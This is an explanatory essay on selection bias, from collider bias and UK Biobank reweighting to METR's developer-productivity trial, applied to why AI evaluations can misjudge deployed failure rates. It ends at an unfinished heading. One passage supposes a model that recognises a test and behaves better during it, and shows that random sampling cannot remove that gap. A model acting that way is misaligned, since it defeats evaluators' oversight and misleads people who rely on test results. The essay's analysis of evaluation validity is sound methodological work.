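# Selection bias and the gap between AI evaluations and deployed behaviour

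## What counts as selection bias in causal epidemiology

Selection bias is an error in a study's conclusion caused by how cases entered the study. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have developed a precise account of it because they rarely control who ends up in their data. People volunteer or refuse, drop out, move away, or die.

AI developers have a version of the same problem. Before releasing a model, they run evaluations in which they give it a sample of prompts, sometimes through hired testers or users who have agreed to take part, and count how often it fails. They use the result to predict how often the model will fail for everyone who uses it. After release, it may fail more or less often than predicted.

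When a model behaves differently in deployment than its evaluation suggested, the evaluation sample may be at fault. It may have included too few of the tasks the model does badly, or whoever compiled the results may have kept or discarded replies based on their content. But a model can also answer the same prompt differently under test, and choosing better prompts would not fix that. These problems need different remedies, so it matters which of them the term "selection bias" covers, and epidemiologists do not fully agree on its scope.

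### Causal graphs and colliders

Much of the modern discussion uses causal graphs, which are diagrams where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, also require that no variable cause itself through a loop of arrows and that the diagram include every common cause of any two variables in it. A path is any route from one variable to another, whichever way the arrows on it point.

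Apart from chance, an exposure (the suspected cause, such as a drug) and an outcome (such as a disease) can be associated in the data because one causes the other or because they share a common cause. For example, smokers are more likely to carry matches and to get lung cancer, so people who carry matches have higher rates of lung cancer even though matches don't cause it. Epidemiologists call the error that results from a common cause confounding.

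In the remaining structure, two variables both affect a third, which is called a collider because two arrowheads meet at it. For example, a genetic variant and smoking might each raise the risk of heart disease but be unrelated to each other. In the whole population, the variant would then be equally common among smokers and non-smokers. Among heart patients, however, those without the variant would smoke more, because they must have become ill for some other reason and smoking is one of the likelier reasons. The analyst creates this association by looking only at cases with one value of the collider, which statisticians call conditioning on it. Conditioning on a consequence of the collider, such as a drug that doctors prescribe for heart disease, has the same effect.

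Holding a common cause fixed blocks the association carried along the path through it, whereas holding a collider fixed opens a path that previously carried none. Adjusting for everything in the dataset can therefore introduce bias as well as remove it.

### The 2004 definition

Hernán and colleagues proposed reserving the term "selection bias" for bias that arises from conditioning on a common effect of two variables, one of which is the exposure or a cause of the exposure, and the other the outcome or a cause of the outcome. Inclusion in the study is usually the common effect, or a consequence of it.

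They argue for the definition on the grounds that it unites errors that textbooks had treated as separate. In 1946 Joseph Berkson pointed out that two diseases unrelated in the population can be associated among hospital patients, since each disease can put a person in hospital. Dropout can bias a trial in the same way. Suppose an HIV drug has side effects that make some patients leave the study, and severe illness makes others leave. Treated patients who stay despite the side effects are less likely to be severely ill than untreated patients who stay, so the drug looks protective even if it does nothing.

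*Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) illustrates bias from dropout with an invented trial of wasabi. Thirty people eat it, thirty do not, and 17 die in each group within the year, so the true risk ratio is 1. But people with heart disease tend to leave the study, and so do people who have to eat wasabi. The investigator can follow only 9 people in the wasabi group, of whom 4 die, and 22 in the other, of whom 11 die. The observed risk ratio is 4/9 divided by 11/22, or 0.89, so wasabi appears to reduce the risk of death.

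The same thing can happen in a log of conversations with an AI model. Imagine 1,000 conversations, 100 by experts in some dangerous subject and 900 by other people. In both groups 10% of the conversations are harmful, so expertise makes no difference. To save storage, a safety engineer keeps every conversation that is by an expert or harmful and discards the rest. The log then contains 190 conversations, made up of all 100 expert conversations, 10 of them harmful, and the 90 harmful conversations by other people. Within the log, the harm rate is 10% for experts and 100% for everybody else. An analyst who sees only the log could conclude that expert conversations are a tenth as likely to be harmful. Expertise and harm both affect whether a conversation is in the log, so inclusion is a collider, and the difference between the groups is entirely collider bias.

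Collider bias has no fixed direction. The engineer's rule was an "or" rule, which makes the two causes negatively associated among the selected cases. *Causal Inference* gives the opposite case, an "and" mechanism, which requires both causes to be present and makes them positively associated among the selected. If the engineer had kept mainly harmful conversations by experts, experts would have looked like the more dangerous group. If expertise and harm each led to logging by an entirely separate route, they would stay unrelated among the conversations that the engineer left out. The bias is generally large only when inclusion depends strongly on both causes. It is extreme in the invented log because the engineer's rule involves no randomness.

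The definition also distinguishes selection bias from confounding. Assigning treatments by coin flip removes confounding, because nothing else can then have caused both the treatment and the outcome. But it doesn't prevent bias from selection that happens afterwards, as the wasabi trial shows.

### Selection without a collider

A sample can be misleading even when no collider is involved. Suppose that 20% of a model's use is agentic, meaning that the model carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor or a browser, and that it fails 5% of those tasks. The other 80% is ordinary chat, where it fails 0.5% of the time. The true failure rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%. If evaluators sample from an older collection of prompts in which only 2% are agentic, their expected result is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.59%. This is less than half the true rate, even though they measured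 each kind of task correctly and excluded no tasks because of their results.

Selection can bias comparisons in the same way, and Hernán (2017) acknowledged in *Selection Bias Without Colliders* that this is a problem for his own field's definition. He wrote that restricting a study to people with some trait can bias the result even when the trait is unrelated to the exposure, provided that the exposure has an effect and the trait's association with the outcome differs between levels of the exposure. Sander Greenland had shown this in 1977 with a hypothetical cohort that people left at rates unrelated to their exposure. The risk ratio among those who remained matched the full cohort's if the exposure was harmless, but differed from it if the exposure was harmful.

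Suppose the example also includes an older model that fails on 8% of agentic tasks and 0.6% of chats. Across real use it fails 2.08% of the time, so the new model is better by 0.68 percentage points. In the evaluators' sample the rates are 0.75% and 0.59%, and the improvement shrinks to 0.16 points. The kind of task is an effect modifier, a trait that makes an effect larger or smaller, and the sample has too little of the kind where the effect is large. If the two models had been equally good at each kind of task, the sample would have correctly shown no difference. In *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies*, Gkatzionis, Davey Smith and Tilling (2026) state the general rule that this kind of bias cannot occur if the exposure affects nobody's outcome, since an effect that is zero for everyone cannot vary. Collider bias, by contrast, can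 produce an apparent effect even when the exposure affects nobody.

The 2004 definition of selection bias leaves out the second error. This makes it precise, but either error misleads a reader of an evaluation. *Toward a Clearer Definition of Selection Bias When Estimating Causal Effects* (Lu et al., 2022) describes the existing definitions as ambiguous and proposes a single broad one, under which selection bias is any departure from the true causal effect in the population before selection that results from selecting the sample. It divides this bias into two types. Type 1 comes from restricting the data to a level of a collider, which makes the estimate wrong even for the people in the sample. Type 2, which could more plainly be called "selection without a collider", comes from restricting the data to a level of an effect modifier. The estimate is then right for the sample but wrong for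 the population it came from.

*A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (Kenah, 2023) argues that the 2004 account covers only bias that would be present if the exposure had no effect. The traditional definition, a systematic difference between the association in the sample and the association among everyone eligible, covers more, but whether a study counts as biased can depend on how the analyst expresses the association, and the definition offers little guidance on what to measure. Kenah instead uses potential outcomes, the outcomes each person would have under each level of exposure. Under his definition, a study has no selection bias if, once an intervention sets the exposure, entry into the study is independent of the outcome among people with the same exposure and the same measured traits. For case-control studies, which recruit people because they have or lack a disease, he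 adds an alternative condition that entry be independent of exposure among people with the same outcome and measured traits. He proves that any study biased under the 2004 definition or the traditional one is also biased under his.

Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, took up a case that the others had passed over, in which the treatment changes who is in the sample. Their example is a company that gives some employees flexible hours and wants to know whether sick days fall. It has data on current employees only. Flexible hours may persuade some people with chronic illnesses to stay who would otherwise have left, so "current employees" would be a different set of people if everybody had the programme. The phrase "the effect in the selected sample" then has more than one meaning. Mathur and Shpitser separate three quantities:

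- the average effect among everyone who ever worked there;
- the average effect among the people who are employees now;
- the "net treatment difference", which compares the sick days of those who would be employees if all had the programme with the sick days of those who would be employees if none had it.

The last is not a causal effect on any fixed group of people, though it may well be the figure the company cares about. A developer faces the same choice after an upgrade. If a new model drives some users away and attracts others, the change in the failure rate in the developer's logs reflects both the change in the model and the change in who uses it.

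Their rules use a causal graph redrawn to show what would happen if everyone received a given treatment. The first rule, for the people in the sample, is that no open path may connect the treatment they actually received with the outcome they would have had under the set treatment, given inclusion and the traits the analyst has adjusted for. If it holds, the sample gives the net treatment difference correctly. The second rule, for generalising from the sample to the population, is that no open path may connect that outcome with inclusion. If both hold, all three quantities are equal and the sample gives them correctly. One argument for these rules is that the 2022 rule for type 1 can fail. When the treatment affects the outcome and inclusion depends only on the outcome, inclusion is not a collider, but the sample may still give the wrong effect for its own members. Lu, Howe and colleagues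 (2025), in *The evolution of selection bias in the recent epidemiologic literature*, accept that earlier work had underexplored selection that depends on treatment, and call the new rules particularly insightful on it.

*Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest definition, counting as selection bias any preferential inclusion that makes the distribution of variables in the sample differ from the distribution in the population. In its example, a government uses a voluntary online survey to estimate how much a free fitness centre improves people's heart health. The respondents are mostly well off and already exercise, so the survey understates the benefit. But the definition would also count a sample with too many left-handed users, even if handedness had no bearing on anything a model did.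 This seems too broad for judging evaluations, where a difference between sample and population matters only if it affects the estimate.

### A failure rate has no exposure

That number is the estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. In nearly all the disputes above, the estimand is the effect of an exposure on an outcome. Many evaluation results are instead rates with no comparison, such as "The model gives a harmful reply in 1.4% of conversations." Such a rate involves no exposure, so there is no common effect of exposure and outcome, and the 2004 definition does not apply to it directly. The rate can still be badly wrong. *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research* notes that selection on the outcome alone, or on the exposure alone, may distort rates and risks. According to Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider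 scope*, epidemiologists readily accept that selection distorts estimates of how common a condition is, but often assume, too optimistically, that it does not distort associations.

Neither kind of result reliably indicates whether the other is sound. The engineer could instead filter the same 1,000 conversations by a different rule, keeping all 100 harmful conversations and a random tenth of the 900 harmless ones, regardless of who wrote them. This log would also hold 190 conversations.

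| Harmful conversations | All use | Log of "expert or harmful" | Log of all harmful, a tenth of harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Others | 90 of 900 (10%) | 90 of 90 (100%) | 90 of 171 (53%) |
| Everyone | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 190 (53%) | 100 of 190 (53%) |

The overall harm rate is 53% in both logs, more than five times the true rate. But the log in the last column correctly shows no difference between experts and other users. It meets Kenah's case-control condition because inclusion depends on whether harm occurred and, given that, not on who the user was. Such data can be used to estimate an odds ratio, which compares groups, but Kenah points out that estimating the risk itself requires outside information about the population. So a collection of failures can be good for finding which users or tasks go wrong more often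 but useless for estimating how often things go wrong.

A single identity covers the error in a rate, whatever its source. Let Y be the outcome, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and let S be inclusion, 1 if the conversation is in the sample and 0 if not. The average of Y among included conversations is

E[Y | S=1] = E[YS] / P(S=1),

because YS is 1 only for failures that are in the sample. The covariance of Y and S is, by definition,

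Cov(Y,S) = E[YS] − E[Y] P(S=1).

Divide this by P(S=1), the share of all conversations that entered the sample, and the result is

E[Y | S=1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y,S) / P(S=1).

The left side is the sample mean minus the population mean. This error is zero exactly when inclusion and failure are uncorrelated across the target population, which is the full set of conversations we want to draw a conclusion about. Sampling too many or too few left-handed users therefore causes no error by itself if they meet failures at the same rate as everyone else. In the "expert or harmful" log, E[YS] is 0.1, E[Y] is 0.1 and P(S=1) is 0.19, so the covariance is 0.081. The error is 0.081/0.19, or 43 percentage points, because the failure rate is 53% in the log and 10% in the population. In the sample with too few agentic tasks, the covariance is negative and the error is −0.81 points, because the failure rate is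 0.59% in the sample and 1.4% in the population.

*Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) states the identity in this form. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng had rewritten it in 2018 as a product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between inclusion and outcome, which Meng called the data defect correlation, f is the sampled fraction of the population, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Even a small correlation can cause a large error. If the evaluators in the agentic example sampled 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, ρ is about −0.023. Most analysts would consider that negligible in any other setting, but here it is enough to cut the measured rate by more than half. A simple random sample of about 210 conversations would typically have an error of the same size. *Exploring the big data paradox for various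 estimands using vaccination data* (2023) concludes more generally that a large sample does not guarantee an accurate answer when the correlation is substantial.

The same paper notes that nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample contains only cases with S equal to 1. The population figure has to come from another source. *Big data, big problems* (2021) describes how researchers did this for surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, by taking the official count of vaccinated Americans as the truth and working backwards to ρ. An AI developer can do the equivalent after release by measuring failures in production traffic, the conversations that real users have with the model. Before release, the developer has to reason about how conversations got into the sample.

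### Before or after the model acted

The most useful thing to establish about the selection process is when it happens. Price (2026), in *Retrieving the Baby*, a philosophical paper about quantum mechanics that opens with a general account of selection bias, separates preselection from postselection. A clinic preselects if it admits only patients with a Y chromosome, whereas researchers postselect if they pull only those patients' records from a clinic that treats everyone. Either can hide a correlation between two diseases that the chromosome causes, but some biases need postselection. The usual example is the wartime bombers whose damage engineers mapped after they returned. The map showed few holes in the most vulnerable places because aircraft hit there had not come back. Survival determines which aircraft are in the sample, and nobody can know in advance which will survive. Bulbulia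 (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, similarly distinguishes restricting the target population at the start of a study from restricting it at the end.

For a failure rate the covariance identity makes the point exact. Let X stand for everything about a conversation before the model replies: who the user is, what the task is, the wording of the prompt. The covariance then splits into two parts:

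Cov(Y,S) = Cov(E[Y|X], E[S|X]) + E[Cov(Y,S | X)].

The first term is large when conversations on which the model tends to fail were unusually likely or unlikely to enter the sample. The second term is large when, among conversations that were alike until the reply, failing changed the chance of entry. The second term is zero if evaluators fixed the sample before the tested model acted and their choice did not alter the replies. All the error then comes from the mix of users and prompts.

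In the agentic example, with task type as X, the mix accounts for the whole error. Weighting each kind of task by its true share gives 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5%, which is 1.4% again. In the "expert or harmful" log, with expertise as X, the mix accounts for none of the error, because both groups have the same true harm rate. The same correction, with experts as 10% of use and others as 90%, gives 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 100%, or 91%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 53%. Weighting relies on assumptions about what the analyst has measured, and it cannot be expected to work when inclusion in the data depended on the reply itself.

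Selection that happens after treatment is assigned can bias a comparison even in a randomised experiment. *Causal Inference* describes an experimenter who looks up at the sky in front of randomly chosen pedestrians to see whether they look up too, and asks for consent to use the data only afterwards. Shy people tend to refuse, and they seldom look up anyway. People who feel tricked also tend to refuse. Those who were tricked and still consented are therefore less likely to be shy than the other volunteers, so looking up would seem contagious even if it were not. If she had asked for consent before randomising, the comparison among volunteers would have been sound, because random assignment cannot affect a decision already made. It would still be unclear whether the result held for people who refuse.

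However, early selection protects a comparison only if the experimenter assigns the exposure. Hernán and colleagues illustrate this with a study of exercise and heart disease among firefighters. People become firefighters before they develop heart disease, so selection precedes the outcome. But a taste for physical activity leads people both to exercise and to become firefighters, while family background affects both who becomes a firefighter and who later develops heart disease. Being a firefighter is thus a common effect, or collider, of that taste and family background, so restricting the study to firefighters links exercise to heart disease even if exercise does nothing. Price's remark that collider bias generally needs postselection still holds, but "post" means after the causes of the collider, which can be well before the outcome.

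The firefighter pattern can arise when users pick their own model. Suppose people who are keen on new software choose the newer of two models and also join a testing programme, and people with unusually hard work join too. Among participants, those using the newer model will tend to have easier work, so it will look better than it is, even though everyone enrolled before either model produced any output. Evaluators can avoid this by running both models on one fixed set of prompts. They still need to check, for each model, whether the prompts were fixed before it acted, since prompts fixed before one model acts can depend on what another model did.

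Some gaps lie outside all of this. The covariance identity takes for granted that a conversation has the same outcome whether or not it is part of a test. If a model recognises a test and behaves better for it, a conversation has two possible outcomes, Y_test and Y_use, and the gap between the measured rate and the rate in use becomes

E[Y_test | S=1] − E[Y_use] = (E[Y_test | S=1] − E[Y_use | S=1]) + Cov(Y_use, S) / P(S=1).

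The bracketed term compares the same conversations under test and in use. A perfectly random sample would bring the covariance to zero without changing this term.

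## UK Biobank: correcting a cohort of volunteers

When a sample has the wrong mix of cases, an analyst who knows the true mix can often correct for it. Epidemiologists have tried this with UK Biobank, a study that follows about half a million British volunteers to learn what causes the diseases of middle and later life. UK Biobank is unusually well suited to this kind of correction, because researchers know something about the people who declined to take part and a census describes the population the volunteers came from.

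### Who joined

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank mailed invitations to 9,238,453 people aged 40 to 69 who lived within about 25 miles of one of its 22 assessment centres, and 503,317 (5.45%) joined. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) found that participation was higher among women than men (6.4% versus 5.1%), among people aged 60 and over than those aged 40 to 44 (9% versus 3%), and in the least deprived areas than in the most deprived (8.3% versus 3.1%).

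The volunteers were also healthier than other people their age. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% of participants smoked, compared with 22% of the general population, and 4.6% reported cardiovascular disease, compared with 10.9%. At ages 70 to 74, men's death rates were 46% lower than the national rate for men, and women's were 56% lower than the rate for women.

No single correction factor would fix all of this. Compared with people of the same age in the country as a whole, participants' cancer rates were only 12% lower for men and 18% lower for women, and their rate of prostate cancer was higher. Fry and colleagues suggest that health-conscious men may be more likely to take the blood test that leads to a diagnosis.

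### How the weights work

Suppose a study invites 50,000 people from affluent areas, where 10% smoke, and 50,000 from deprived areas, where 30% smoke. The true smoking rate is 20%. If 8% of the affluent invitees and 3% of the deprived ones join, rates close to those in UK Biobank, the study gets 4,000 affluent participants, including 400 smokers, and 1,500 deprived participants, including 450 smokers. The raw smoking rate is 850 out of 5,500, or 15.5%.

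Inverse-probability weighting weights each participant by the inverse of their chance of joining. An affluent participant had an 8% chance and so counts as 1/0.08 = 12.5 people, while a deprived participant, with a 3% chance, counts as 1/0.03 = 33.3. The 400 affluent smokers therefore represent 5,000 people and the 450 deprived smokers represent 15,000. The weighted total is 20,000 smokers among 100,000 people, the correct 20%.

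Standardisation, the correction that worked for the agentic tasks earlier, gives the same answer by weighting each group by its share of the population: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

Post-stratification weights each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Affluent people are 50% of the population but 72.7% of the sample, so each affluent participant counts as 0.69 of a person and each deprived participant as 1.83. The weighted sample has 1,100 smokers out of 5,500 people, again 20%.

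The methods agree for a general reason. With Y and S as before, let X be a person's measured traits and p(X) the chance of joining for people with those traits. Then

E[SY / p(X)] = E[p(X) × E[Y | X, S=1] / p(X)] = E[E[Y | X, S=1]].

The left side is the inverse-probability-weighted average and the right side is the standardised one. *Data integration in causal inference* gives the same equivalence for treatment effects. In practice the two methods can give different answers because they rely on different statistical models. When there are many traits, most combinations have few or no participants, so the analyst has to model the outcome for standardisation or who joins for inverse-probability weighting.

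Cole and Stuart applied this kind of weighting to clinical trials in 2010. According to *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials*, they used logistic regression to estimate each person's chance of taking part, then weighted participants by the inverse of that chance. This is straightforward if the researcher has a list of the whole population that shows who took part. More often, the researcher has the study's participants and a separate survey of the population, and cannot tell whether anyone is in both. The usual approach is to stack the two datasets and estimate P, the probability that a person with given traits comes from the study. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* then recommends "weighting by the odds", which gives each participant a weight of (1−P)/P.

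In the smoking example, suppose a survey covers 1,000 people, half from affluent areas and half from deprived ones. In the stacked data, P is 4,000/4,500 for affluent people and 1,500/2,000 for deprived people, so the weights are 0.125 and 0.333. A deprived participant counts 2.67 times as much as an affluent one, as before. Using 1/P instead would give a smoking rate of 16.2%, hardly better than the raw figure.

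### What has to be true

All these methods assume exchangeability, meaning that participants and non-participants with the same measured traits would have the same outcomes on average. *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* (2019) writes this for treatment effects as E[Yᵃ | X, S=1] = E[Yᵃ | X], where Yᵃ is the outcome a person would have under treatment a, X is their measured traits, and S=1 means they participated.

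In the smoking example, weighting gives the wrong rate if exchangeability fails. Suppose 300 of the 15,000 smokers and 1,200 of the 35,000 non-smokers in the deprived areas join. The study still has 1,500 participants from deprived areas, so the weights do not change. But only 20% of those participants smoke, and the weighted rate is 15%. That is closer to the truth than the new raw rate of 12.7% but still 5 points too low, and researchers could not detect the error from the study's own data.

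Positivity is the requirement that everyone in the target population had some chance of being in the sample, or P(S=1 | X=x) > 0 for every combination of traits x that occurs in that population. If nobody from the deprived areas had joined, no weighting could have made up for their absence. UK Biobank invited nobody under 40, so weighting cannot make it represent people in their thirties.

The analyst also needs to know how the traits are distributed in the target population, and the study must have measured them in much the same way as the census or survey used for comparison. Even a trait that strongly affects who joins can't be used to correct the bias if only the study recorded it.

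Finally, taking part must not itself change the outcome. *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues, 2019) discusses a trial of two kinds of weight-loss surgery. An invitation that explains the dangers of obesity might prompt people to exercise, and staff may give participants advice about diet at their regular clinic visits. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers randomly chose whom to ask for informed consent and then gave everyone a placebo. The people they had not asked reported better sleep.

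Weighting cannot remove an effect like this, because it is present in every participant's data, as it would be if an AI model behaved differently whenever someone tested it. In UK Biobank, the assumption is fairly easy to accept for the traits recorded at the start, because visiting an assessment centre does not change a person's age or education, and probably has little effect on whether they own their home.

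### What reweighting changed

van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, compared the volunteers with a random 5% sample of the 2011 Census, which had a response rate of 95%. They kept only census respondents of the right age who lived in the areas from which UK Biobank had recruited, which left 687,491 people. They then modelled participation using traits such as age, sex, education, employment, housing and self-reported health, along with the interactions between them. The weights brought the volunteers much closer to the population they came from.

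| Share of people | Census, eligible for UK Biobank | UK Biobank | UK Biobank, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Retired | 24.9% | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Owning their home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| With a university education or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |

Volunteering also distorted associations between traits. Van Alten and colleagues tested 21 of these associations, and all of them differed between UK Biobank and the census. In the census, people who reported poor health were about 50 percentage points less likely to have paid work than other people, but among the volunteers the gap was 30 points.

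Some associations in UK Biobank had the wrong sign. In the census, people born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health, but in UK Biobank they were about half a point less likely. Age and health both affect who volunteers, so participation is a collider, and the older people who joined were unusually healthy for their age.

Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023), in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, used a different reference, the Health Survey for England. It is much smaller, with 21,816 usable respondents and a response rate of 64–68%, but it records traits the census lacks, including smoking, drinking, weight and income. They built their weights from 14 variables and found similar distortions. For example, the correlation between employment status and overall health was −0.25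 in the survey and −0.06 in UK Biobank.

The study focused mainly on genetics, where weighting mostly changed the size of results and seldom their direction. Of 1,690 associations between a genetic variant and a trait, 25% became at least a fifth weaker and 17% at least a fifth stronger, with no evidence that any changed sign. Genetic correlations, which measure how far the same variants influence two traits, changed by 0.07 on average and by 0.31 at most. Seventeen of the 153 correlations changed sign, but the difference between the weighted and unweighted figures was not statistically significant for any of them. The largest changes involved behaviour and social circumstances, such as education, diet and smoking, while physical measures like blood pressure changed less.

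To measure how well the weights worked, Schoeler and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between UK Biobank and the reference survey disappeared after weighting:

(|r_ref − r_UKB| − |r_ref − r_weighted|) / |r_ref − r_UKB|,

where each r is the correlation between the same two traits, in the survey, in the raw UK Biobank data and in the weighted data. A value of 1 means that weighting removed all the bias. The average was 0.91, with a range from 0.58 to 0.998. van Alten and colleagues report average reductions of 87% for associations between yes-or-no traits and 78% for associations between traits with more values.

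These percentages probably overstate how well the method works, since both teams tested their weights on the same variables they had used to build them. In a harder test, van Alten and colleagues took each association in turn, removed both of its variables from the participation model and estimated the weights again. The reduction in bias fell from 87% to about 69%. The lower figure seems a better guide to how much the weights reduce bias for a trait the census didn't record, but even 69% may be optimistic, because the variables left in the model are often closely related to the ones removed.

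The weights also make estimates less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can dominate the result. If the weights w are scaled to average 1, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + Var(w)).

In the smoking example, the variance of the weights is 0.26, so 5,500 participants give an effective sample of about 4,360. UK Biobank's weights vary much more. Schoeler and colleagues' weights ranged from 0.02 to 50, and reduced the effective sample for their genetic analyses from as many as 283,749 people to 102,215. Van Alten and colleagues put the effective size at 24% to 41% of the original 491,268 participants, with an average of 32%, or about 157,000 people. This is a large loss of precision, but it is usually worth accepting if the full sample would give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

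Weighting can also make an estimate worse, though Schoeler and colleagues consider this extremely unlikely for their genetic results. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* (Gkatzionis and Burgess, 2018) tested weighting in simulations. Mendelian randomization estimates the effect of an exposure by using genetic variants that influence it as a kind of natural experiment. In the simulations, the exposure had no effect on the outcome but did affect who entered the sample. When a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure multiplied the odds of selection by 1.65, the analysis falsely found an effect 6.6% of the time, close to the 5% expected by chance. This rose to 78% when the same increase multiplied the odds by 7.39. Weighting reduced the bias if the model of selection was correct, but increased it if the bias was moderate and the model was wrong.

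### Whether the volunteers need to be representative

Some epidemiologists think all this effort has the wrong goal. In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) accept that a representative sample may be essential for an opinion poll or for public-health purposes, but argue that representativeness is "not a reasonable aim for a scientific study". Immunologists who experiment on hamsters, for example, deliberately choose very unrepresentative samples, because a cause is easier to isolate when the animals are alike. According to *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, Rothman and colleagues also argued that several unrepresentative samples, such as samples of different age groups, can reveal an effect that would be hidden in one pooled sample.

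Fry and colleagues defend UK Biobank in a similar way. They say researchers studying how ethnicity relates to disease should recruit many people from each ethnic group. Researchers could learn little about anyone else from a representative British sample, which would be mostly white.

Batty, Gale and colleagues (2020) tested the defence in *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank*. They compared UK Biobank with 18 nationally representative surveys from England and Scotland, which had an average response rate of 68% and included 89,895 people of the same ages. National registries recorded deaths in both groups. The study compared people who had ever smoked with people who never had, using the hazard ratio, which compares death rates over the follow-up period. The ratio for death from cardiovascular disease was 2.04 in UK Biobank and 1.99 in the surveys. All 17 risk factors they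 examined were associated with cardiovascular death in the expected direction in both groups, even though the death rate was markedly lower among the volunteers.

However, existing cardiovascular disease predicted cardiovascular death more strongly in UK Biobank than in the surveys, and smoking predicted lung cancer death less strongly. Van Alten and colleagues object that surveys with a 68% response rate may also have volunteer bias, and that earlier comparisons looked only at mortality.

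The choice of associations also matters. Batty and colleagues deliberately picked well-established risk factors, many of them strong, and a moderate bias is unlikely to reverse a strong association. The 21 associations in the census comparison were between traits recorded at the same time, and several of those traits, such as health and education, are closely tied to volunteering. Few people would read the link between owning a home and being retired as causal. So both sets of results can be right. But correcting for volunteering can change mortality associations too. When van Alten and colleagues applied their weights, the hazard ratio for people who did no physical activity, relative to those who did more than 7.5 hours a week, rose from 1.34 to 2.03.

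The defence is strongest for ratios. Suppose that in the general population 4 in 1,000 smokers and 2 in 1,000 non-smokers die each year of some disease, and that among volunteers both rates are half as high. The rate ratio is then 2 in both the population and the volunteers. This depends on volunteers having the same proportional advantage whether or not they smoke. If the advantage is larger among smokers, the ratio among volunteers will be too low.

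Even when the ratio is right, other measures of the same effect can be wrong. Smoking is associated with 2 extra deaths per 1,000 people in the general population but only 1 per 1,000 among the volunteers. A health service that used the volunteers' figure to estimate how many deaths it could prevent would get half the true number.

Disease prevalence and a model's failure rate are both estimated without a comparison group, so selection bias has no chance to cancel out. The two sides agree that UK Biobank is unsuitable for estimating how common diseases are in the population. Fry and colleagues state this themselves, and Batty and colleagues note that UK Biobank's principal investigators say the same. A developer who wants to estimate a failure rate from an unrepresentative sample therefore has to rely on weighting and its assumptions.

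## METR's developer trial: volunteers who would not work without AI

UK Biobank only observed its volunteers. In a randomised trial, researchers decide who gets the exposure, but people can still refuse to take part. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had this problem when it tried to find out whether AI tools help software developers work faster.

The trial measured AI's effect on people's work rather than a model's behaviour, so it produced no failure rate to compare with deployment. But it had a clear exposure (permission to use AI) and a clear outcome (the time a task took), so the epidemiological account applies to it directly. Developers could also refuse at several points, both before and after METR assigned the exposure.

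### The two studies

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers and paid them $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

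The estimand was the percentage change in average time:

change = E[time | AI allowed] / E[time | AI not allowed] − 1.

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but they were also slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts. Adjusted for that, the difference was 19%. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

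METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR cut the pay to $50 an hour. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) announced that METR would redesign the experiment because its results had become unreliable.

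| Group | Developers | Hourly pay | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero. METR (2026) thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this on conversations with participants and calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The later figure comes from people who took part in both studies, but the change from +19% to −18% still does not isolate the improvement in the tools, because only ten of the original 16 returned, for a third of the pay, and they chose which tasks to submit.

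It is also unclear how far the early result applies to other developers and projects. An outside reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, treats the trial as one of many that researchers could have run under different conditions. It estimates a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed developers down on average across such trials, depending on the starting assumptions. A single trial contains no information about how much results vary between trials, so the author had to assume this, partly by borrowing figures from medicine and economics. The reanalysis is a useful warning against generalising from 16 people, but its percentages depend heavily on the assumed variation.

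### Refusals before the coin flip

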